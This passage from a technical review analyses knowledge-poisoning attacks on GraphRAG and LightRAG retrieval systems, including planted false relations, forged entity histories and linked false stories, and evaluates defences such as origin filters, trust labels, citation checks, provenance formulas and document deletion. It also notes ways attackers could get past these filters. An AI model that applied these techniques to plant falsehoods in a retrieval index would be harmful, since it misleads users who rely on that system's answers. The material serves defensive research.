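The limit of 512 communities may not have affected the experiments, since every community would have been eligible if the collections had fewer than that. Chen and colleagues write that the simplified search performs about as well as the original on the small datasets used in research, but they do not show separate attack results for the two.

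According to the guide to the code, nano-GraphRAG clusters only the largest connected part of the graph, as Microsoft's software does by default. This may be another reason for the low rates, because an isolated group of planted entities would never get into a community summary, although local search could still find it. KEPo's links to real entities should keep more of its story in the part that the software summarizes.

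This fits the global search results, where KEPo succeeded about three times as often as PoisonedRAG. But GRAGPoison also starts from a real entity, and Chen and colleagues' reduced version of it did no better than PoisonedRAG, so a connection to the main graph wasn't enough in that case.

### Linking several false stories

Chen and colleagues tried to make summarization help the attacker by joining several false stories into one larger community. They expected this community to carry more weight in retrieval and the stories to support each other.

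The method starts with a separate KEPo text for each target question and connects the pairs of texts whose attacker-chosen answers are most similar. Texts connected directly or through other texts form a group. The attacker then finds the entity with the most links in each text's graph, and a language model writes false relations between these entities.

The average success rate on GraphRAG's global search rose only 1.4 points, from 31.7 to 33.1 percent, and only 0.7 points on questions the system had previously answered correctly. On MuSiQue it rose from 10.3 to 10.7 percent. Linking more texts raised the success rate, but the gains slowed after about five texts, and the rate fell slightly with eight.

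The overall success rate rose on all three question sets for every system and search mode, so the effect is probably real. But the rate also rose by 1.0 point on average in plain RAG, which has no communities. The extra text itself could account for most of the gain by giving the search more planted material to find.

The results therefore provide little evidence that larger communities amplify falsehoods. They don't rule it out either, because Chen and colleagues do not report whether the linked stories ended up in the same community. As the Stuxnet example showed, planted entities with many links to each other can form a community separate from the real ones. The model would then write a separate report on the false stories. Such a report would hardly dilute them, but the community might draw on few chunks and rank low.

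### The questions that summaries are for

Community summaries are written mainly to answer broad questions, which the attack studies barely test. Two of Chen and colleagues' three question sets come from GraphRAG-Bench. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes that benchmark's four types of question, which range from retrieving a fact to creative writing. Even its example of a question that requires summarizing is narrow, asking what role one character, a Cornish boatman, plays for visitors to the region.

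Chen and colleagues left out the creative tasks because they have no single correct answer. They also don't give separate results for the summarizing questions, so readers can't tell from the published averages whether attacks worked better on those questions.

An attack's success rate is harder to define for a broad question. Suppose someone asks for the main techniques that computer worms use, and the answer lists nine real ones and a planted one. The answer is mostly correct, but the attack has still exposed the user to a falsehood. If the user wanted a list of techniques to defend against, omitting a real technique might do more harm than adding a false one.

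The usual evaluation of global search might not detect either error. Edge and colleagues had a language model compare answers for qualities such as comprehensiveness and diversity, with no correct answers to check them against. Adding a false technique could even make an answer look more comprehensive. Han and colleagues found that a language model's choice also changed with the order of the answers.

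In Microsoft's published answer to the vaccination example, the standard search attributed falling rates partly to "the false claim linking the MMR vaccine to autism". The word "false" survived extraction, summarization and both rounds of answering. But the news articles had probably labelled the claim as false, which planted text would not do, and the model would have learned in training that it was false.

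Edge and colleagues' methods could support a direct test. They had a model invent users and tasks for a collection and write broad questions for each. They then extracted factual claims from the answers. Researchers could plant a known set of false claims, ask such questions, and count how many of the false claims appear in the answers. They could also check whether each one appears as fact, as a disputed claim, or as an error.

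### How models summarize conflicting sources

Other summarization research offers some clues about why a claim might disappear or gain strength. These studies did not test GraphRAG. Their authors mostly wanted to preserve honest disagreement, but a method that protects a minority view may also protect a planted falsehood.

A summary can omit a claim that appears in only a minority of its sources. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) describes a method that represents each cluster of texts by a summary. In one example of how this can fail, two customers ask about booking train tickets and a third wants to cancel and get a refund, but the summary mentions only booking. A summary could omit one planted document among many in the same way, but it could also omit the only document that states the truth. The example doesn't show how often this happens.

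*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier studies to warn that, in scientific and systematic reviews, models may drift toward a "spurious consensus" when the evidence conflicts. A similar drift in GraphRAG could help or hurt an attacker, depending on which claim the model treats as the consensus.

The sources in these experiments are also more evenly balanced than in a typical poisoning attack. *MODS* (2025) describes a way to write balanced summaries by having a separate "speaker" represent each document. Its two test sets have about ten documents per question, and minority views make up 35 percent of the material in one and 38 percent in the other. One false document among ten would make up only 10 percent. Results from such sets may therefore be little help in predicting whether a single planted claim would survive.

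Some prompts for careful summarizing treat agreement between documents as a sign of reliability. *ConflictScore* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a prompt that discourages definite statements unless several documents clearly and consistently support them. This helps against a single false document, but an attacker could plant the same claim in several differently worded documents.

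A more cautious news-summary prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) tells the model to build the summary around facts that the articles share. When important details conflict, the prompt tells it to give both versions with attribution instead of "the most widely repeated one". Under this rule, the summary would include both a false claim and the version that contradicts it.

These prompts show what researchers ask models to do, but not how well the models comply or how many repetitions it takes for a model to accept a false claim. A useful experiment would keep the true evidence fixed and vary only the number of planted documents, with and without signs that they share a source.

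The *ConflictScore* prompt also includes instructions to use phrases such as "some sources suggest" and to name the document behind a statement. The model that writes GraphRAG's community summaries could not fully follow such instructions, because the merged descriptions it receives don't identify their sources. Changing the summary prompt would help only if earlier steps kept the sources separate.

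Before a claim appears in a global answer, a model may rewrite it up to six times: during extraction, when condensing descriptions, in a small community's summary, in a parent summary, in a partial answer and in the final answer. Suppose each rewrite has an 80 percent chance of keeping the claim, and each rewrite that keeps it has a 70 percent chance of also keeping the word "reportedly". After six rewrites, the claim would survive 26 percent of the time, but only 12 percent of the surviving claims would still have the hedge. Summarizing would therefore make the claim less likely to appear, but more likely to be stated as fact when it does.

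The numbers are invented, and real rewrites are not independent. A claim that survives one summary is probably prominent, so the next summary is more likely to keep it. In Luo and colleagues' experiments on agent memory, paraphrasing the attacker's message once did not reduce the attack's success.

Repeated summarizing also need not lose facts if the search can still retrieve more detailed text. Han and colleagues tested RAPTOR, which clusters and summarizes text at several levels without extracting entities and relations, and can retrieve from different levels. It answered 57.1 percent of the questions about novels correctly, the same as plain RAG and far more than GraphRAG's global search. Global search may therefore do poorly more because it reads only summaries than because the text was summarized.

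No published GraphRAG study appears to have counted how many planted claims remain at each level of the community summaries. Such a count would need to separate claims that disappear from those that lose only their hedge or source. It would also need to track true claims of similar prominence, because removing true and false claims at the same rate does not make a summary more accurate.

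## Detecting, filtering and removing poisoned content

A defence against poisoning can run at several points, which differ in what it can examine. Before indexing, a filter can check each whole document and its origin. At query time, a defence can check only the descriptions, summaries and chunks that the search retrieved. After an attack is discovered, the operator has to remove the planted text from an index in which a model has already merged it with true statements.

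### Screening documents before indexing

Many filters rely on perplexity, because text written by a model may be more or less predictable than text written by people. Liang and colleagues compared the perplexity of clean passages with that of GRAGPoison's planted ones and reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random planted passage looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Passages written by GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

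Passages written by the smaller Llama model were easier to spot, with an AUC of 0.68, but a filter that caught 80 percent of them also flagged 60 percent of the clean text. In a corpus of 1,000 passages with 10 planted ones, that filter would flag 8 planted passages and 594 clean ones. A reviewer would have to read about 75 flagged passages to find each planted one.

The paper names OpenAI's cl100k_base as the model behind these scores. That is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear what calculated the perplexity. The poor result is still plausible, because "Stuxnet uses Process Hollowing" is about as predictable as "Stuxnet uses DLL Injection", and many legitimate documents are now also written with a language model.

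Park and colleagues report that a perplexity filter and a paraphrasing defence each missed more than 99 percent of their attacks on Microsoft GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2. These attacks edit the finished index, so the results are weak evidence of how well either defence would screen documents. The reported detection rates were below 0.1 percent, which could also happen if a filter were set to flag almost nothing.

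Trust labels rate a passage by its origin rather than its wording. Liang and colleagues added a sentence to each passage in the MuSiQue corpus rating its trustworthiness, with 5 out of 5 for clean sources and 3 out of 5 for questionable ones. GRAGPoison's success rate fell from 89.2 to 45.7 percent, by far the largest drop of any defence they tried. The true effect may be larger, because the success rate also counts questions the system would have got wrong without the attack. If those made up 20 percent of the questions, the labels cut the share of otherwise correct answers that the attack spoiled from 86.5 to 32.1 percent.

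Liang and colleagues' experiment assumed that someone already knew which sources were doubtful, and it did not test wrong labels. A real operator would have to guess, and would sometimes give a low rating to an honest forum post or a high one to a hijacked official page. Because the label is just a sentence in the passage, an attacker could also write a favorable one into the planted text, unless the software removes such sentences first.

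It is also unclear how the labels reached the answering model. A sentence about trustworthiness names no entity, so the extractor may leave it out of the graph, and the model may have seen that sentence mainly in the original chunks. Liang and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a more thorough version that attaches a trust score to every entity, relation and summary and uses it in ranking. This version would need a rule for descriptions with mixed sources, such as the description of Stuxnet, where one clause comes from document D and the rest from A and B.

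### Defences at question time

Rewording the user's question before the search is a common defence for plain RAG, where a planted passage often copies the expected question. Another option is to let the answering model use what it learned in training. GraphRAG's standard prompt forbids statements without supporting evidence in the retrieved material, and Liang and colleagues removed that restriction. The table shows GRAGPoison's success rate without a defence and with each of these two:

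| Question set | No defence | Reworded question | Model's own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 91.1% | 89.6% | 89.0% |
| Geographical | 81.1% | 81.1% | 78.9% |
| Medical | 83.5% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Cyber-security | 98.2% | 98.2% | 97.3% |

Rewording the query fails because the attack doesn't depend on its wording. "How can one mitigate Stuxnet?" and "What protects a computer against the Stuxnet worm?" both lead local search to the Stuxnet node, where the false relation is attached. The model's own knowledge is of little use against a claim that Stuxnet changed its technique after the training data ended. Liang and colleagues also only allowed the model to draw on its knowledge, and did not ask it to verify anything.

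Chen and colleagues found much the same for KEPo, their forged-history attack. Its success on GraphRAG barely changed when they paraphrased the question, had the model ignore instructions, or screened the prompt for attacks. The last two defenses target injected commands, which KEPo's text doesn't contain.

Another approach is to generate several answers and check whether they disagree. Liang and colleagues had GraphRAG answer each question three times from the same retrieved material, with some randomness in the wording, and used a language model to compare the reasoning behind the answers. This stopped roughly 10 percent of attacks on the geographical and medical questions and had no effect on the cyber-security set.

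The answers can only disagree if the model sometimes uses the true relation and sometimes the false one. If it uses the false relation every time, its three wrong answers will agree, which would explain why the method failed on the set where the attack was strongest. Drawing the three answers from different evidence would be a better test. RobustRAG, a defence for plain RAG, does this by answering from each retrieved passage separately and then combining the results. Liang and colleagues argue that this defence doesn't carry over to GraphRAG, where the retrieved entities, relations, summaries and chunks are interwoven.

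Asking the model how confident it is doesn't help detect poisoned answers either. He had LightRAG's answering model rate its confidence from 1 to 5, first on a clean index and then on one where passage poisoning targeted half the questions. Of the answers with the top rating, 91.4 percent were correct on the clean index and 61.6 percent on the poisoned one. On the poisoned index, the model still gave three quarters of its answers the top rating, and when a correct answer was compared with a wrong one, the correct answer was no more likely to have the higher rating.

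Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha presented HoG-GRAG, a defence designed for multi-hop questions, at the 2026 ACL conference. According to He, the system splits a question into ordered sub-questions, looks for inconsistencies at each step, and removes the entities and relations it considers compromised. If the question were how to mitigate Stuxnet, the first sub-question would ask which technique the worm uses. If the system found both DLL Injection and Process Hollowing, it would have a reason to investigate before looking for countermeasures. A check of the final answer alone might miss the problem, because a defence against Process Hollowing is a sensible answer once the model relies on the false relation.

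The design fits GRAGPoison well because that attack corrupts a middle step. It should be weaker where the step contains no visible conflict. If an attacker has replaced DLL Injection with another name throughout a trusted page, the true relation may be missing, which leaves nothing to compare. A forged update makes the conflict look like a legitimate change. Two relations can also differ when both are true, so a system that removes one whenever they differ would delete true relations from an unpoisoned graph.

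### Three defences tested together

He's thesis contains the most detailed test of defences on a graph system. The test used the LightRAG index of building regulations, poisoned with the thesis's adapted version of GRAGPoison. The attack targeted 72 of the 150 questions, and the other 78 served as a control. He tested three defences in all eight on/off combinations, asking every question three times.

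**Origin filter.** The software gives each retrieved chunk a score $S$ and keeps the chunks that score highest:

$$S = \alpha M + \beta T - \gamma U$$

Here $M$ is the chunk's similarity to the question, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed weights. The trust term $T$, which in practice determines the outcome, is 2 for a chunk from an unaltered file on the approved list and −1 for a chunk from any other file. The outlier term $U$ penalizes both near-duplicates of unusual length or style and chunks that only one of the system's search paths ranked highly.

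The value check uses a table of 145 approved values from the official text, such as minimum widths. The software compares numerical relations in the retrieved part of the graph with this table and removes any that contradict it.

In a citation check, a separate model compares each sentence of the answer with the sources it cites. If the sources don't support a sentence, or if any source contradicts it, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original text.

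In the table, a refusal counts as a failure to answer correctly. The last column follows from the totals in the thesis.

| Defences switched on | Attack succeeded | Refused, poisoned questions | Correct, poisoned questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.0% | 42.1% | 87.6% |
| Origin filter | 2.3% | 0.0% | 85.6% | 92.7% |
| Value check | 16.7% | 0.0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
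| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 19.7% |
| Origin filter and value check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 89.3% |
| Origin filter and citation check | 0.0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.5% |
| Value check and citation check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 20.5% |
| All three | 0.0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 26.1% |

Combining all three defences gave the lowest attack success rate, but the combined system correctly answered only a sixth of the poisoned questions, compared with 42 percent for the undefended system. It also failed on about three quarters of the unattacked questions. The usual attack success rate counts both refusals and correct answers as failed attacks, so a system that refused every question would score zero. A success rate under a defence is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate and the accuracy on unattacked questions. The thesis reports that none of the papers it reviews gives the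 share of questions a defence refuses.

In the main run, the citation check withheld answers only when the checking model could not confirm a sentence, never because it found a contradiction. This was partly because LightRAG's references name whole files, which meant the model had to compare each sentence with many unrelated chunks. A check against the exact passage might withhold far fewer answers.

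Better references would not solve the underlying problem, because a planted passage does support the wrong answer. A citation check can show that an answer matches its sources, but not that the sources are true. Without the origin filter, the checking model tended to be more confident about wrong answers than about correct ones.

The value check had no measurable effect. It applied to only 67 of the questions, because many rules can't be expressed as a single number. The planted claim that a different rule applied also didn't contradict any value in the table. Even where the check removed a relation, the planted chunks stayed in the prompt.

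The origin filter provided nearly all the protection. It admits only chunks from an approved list of documents and does not check whether their content is true. In a run with all the defences on, the candidates included about 55 planted chunks per poisoned question. None of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from a planted document, because no planted document was on the list. The few attacks that still succeeded probably came through merged descriptions. The trust term would not hinder an attacker who got a document onto the approved list.

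On a clean index, the filter left accuracy unchanged when its outlier term used LightRAG's local search as one of its paths, but lowered accuracy by 32 points when it used global search instead. An operator who copies the filter without its exact settings could lose many correct answers even when there is no attack.

The defences also interfered with each other, which testing them separately would not have revealed. The origin filter raised accuracy on poisoned questions by 43.5 points on its own, but by 14.8 points when the citation check was already on, because the check withheld many answers that the filter had made correct.

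He also built three variants of the attack, each designed to get past one of the defences. None did better than the ordinary attack, but this is weak evidence of robustness. With all the defences on, the origin filter blocked every planted chunk, so the variants could not take effect. The attacker in these tests wrote each text once, without trying it against the defence and revising it. He tested the eight combinations only against the relation attack, although passage poisoning had succeeded more often on the same system.

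### Tracing an answer to its sources

An investigator looking for poisoned text can start with the sources an answer cites, but checking only those may miss a planted one. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) examines systems in which an agent moves through the graph step by step before it answers. Removing the entities that an answer cited usually changed the answer and lowered accuracy, which shows that the citations mattered. But entities that the agent had visited without citing them could also affect how it found and interpreted evidence. A log of everything the agent retrieved would help investigators check those entities too.

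El Amrani and Galárraga avoid this problem in GraphRAGProv, where the answer is the result of a database query written by a model. During extraction, the model must quote the source text that supports the subject, relation and object of each statement. Ordinary software then searches the source for each quotation and rejects it as exact evidence if it can't find it.

If two documents make the same statement, the system keeps two records with separate identifiers. The database attaches a formula to each answer that shows which records produced it. Multiplication means that the answer needed both records, and addition means that either would have been enough. Let $a$ and $b$ be the records from documents A and B that Stuxnet uses DLL Injection, and $c$ the record from C that Behavior Prevention on Endpoint mitigates DLL Injection. The formula for the answer to the mitigation question is

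$$P = (a + b) \times c$$

Such a formula also shows how deleting a document would affect the answer. Setting $a$ to zero leaves $b \times c$, so the answer remains without document A, but setting $c$ to zero makes the whole formula zero, so the answer disappears. If a wrong answer depended on the false relation from document D, every term in its formula would contain $d$, and removing D would remove the answer. Microsoft's merged descriptions don't allow this calculation, because nothing links a clause to its document.

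In the test of 400 questions, the system returned 327 answers, 311 of them with a complete trace to the source text. The other 16, all from MuSiQue, had no readable formula. These figures are favourable because the model already had the expected answers. El Amrani and Galárraga did not test planted text or deletion.

A complete trace also doesn't mean that the reasoning was sound. Asked when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* stopped operating, the system returned the right year, 1986, from two statements that the sources supported, but its query never checked that the company had published the game. If document D were planted, the trace would still correctly lead to a sentence in D that states what the graph records. The user would know that the answer depended on D, but would still have to decide whether to believe it.

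### Deleting a document after indexing

In plain RAG, an operator can delete a document's chunks and their embeddings, and later searches will no longer find them. In a graph with community summaries, the document's content has spread further. To remove document D from the Stuxnet index, the system would have to do the following:

1. Delete D's chunks, along with any entity or relation that appears in no other document. In the example, these are Process Hollowing and its relation to Stuxnet.
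2. Rewrite the description of every entity and relation that D shares with other documents, and recompute its embedding. The new description of Stuxnet must come from what the extractor recorded for A and B, since rewriting the old description could carry the false claim along.
3. Subtract D's contribution from the edge weights and run the clustering again.
4. Rewrite the summary of every community that has changed, and then every higher-level summary that drew on those.

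The last two steps can affect text that never contained the falsehood. In the earlier clustering example, planted text with five supporting entities moved Stuxnet out of the community containing DLL Injection and its countermeasures. Once D is removed, all four original entities belong to one community again. The summary about DLL Injection was accurate, but the community it describes no longer exists.

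The number of summaries that need rewriting after an entity is corrected depends on how stable the communities are. In Edge and colleagues' podcast index, correcting one entity would require rewriting at most four summaries, one per level, if the communities stayed the same. If the new clustering moved many entities to different communities, hundreds of the 2,680 summaries could need rewriting.

Partial fixes leave some of the poisoned content in place. Deleting only the chunks, like filtering them at question time, leaves the descriptions and summaries made from them. Editing a false claim out of a summary doesn't change the relation it came from, so the claim can return the next time the model writes that summary. Adding a document with a correction gives the model one more description to draw on but doesn't remove the false one.

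Microsoft's table schema has fields for merging new documents into an existing index, but merging doesn't remove old material. The surest way to clean a poisoned index is to rebuild it from a corpus without the planted documents. Rebuilding is expensive for a large collection, and the operator must first find every planted document.

LightRAG has less to repair because it writes no community summaries. Guo and colleagues added document deletion in August 2025. When an operator deletes a document, the software can rebuild the affected entities and relations from extraction results saved during indexing, without the model rereading the remaining documents. LightRAG saves these results by default, according to its developer documentation. Deleting D would remove Process Hollowing and its relation, and restore the description of Stuxnet to what A and B supplied. By default, the software also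 stores the model's responses and reuses them for repeated prompts, so it would be prudent to clear any stored answers about Stuxnet.

The saved list of sources may be incomplete, however, because LightRAG limits how many chunks and file names it records for each entity or relation. By default, it stops updating a description once it reaches the chunk limit. This protects a well-documented entity from poison that arrives late, but it also prevents later true documents from correcting earlier poison. If the operator chooses to keep updating instead, a document might influence a description without remaining on its list of sources. An investigator who searches by file name could also miss a planted document, because its name may not have been recorded.

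If ten planted documents all mention Stuxnet, deleting them one by one can make the model rewrite the same description ten times, and the first nine versions may still contain planted text. he-yufeng (2026) proposed a change to LightRAG's code that postpones rebuilding until the whole batch is deleted and skips entities that no longer exist. According to a review comment, if the rebuilding failed, the reported status could hide the need for a manual retry. An operator could then believe the poison was gone while the old descriptions were still in use. Searching the stored descriptions for the false claim after a deletion would reveal this.

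FalkorDB, which makes a graph database, documents a narrower cleanup for its GraphRAG software. Each relation carries the identifiers of the chunks it came from. When a document changes, the software replaces its chunks, extracts its entities again, and deletes any entity that no remaining chunk mentions, along with its relations. This would remove Process Hollowing if only D mentioned it. If an honest document also described the technique, the entity would stay, and the software would need to check the relation's chunk identifiers to detect that the link to Stuxnet had lost its only source.

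None of these methods is enough when the attacker has edited a trusted page instead of adding a new one. Deleting the page would remove its true statements along with the false ones. The operator has to restore an earlier, clean version of the page, index it, and rebuild everything the altered page affected.
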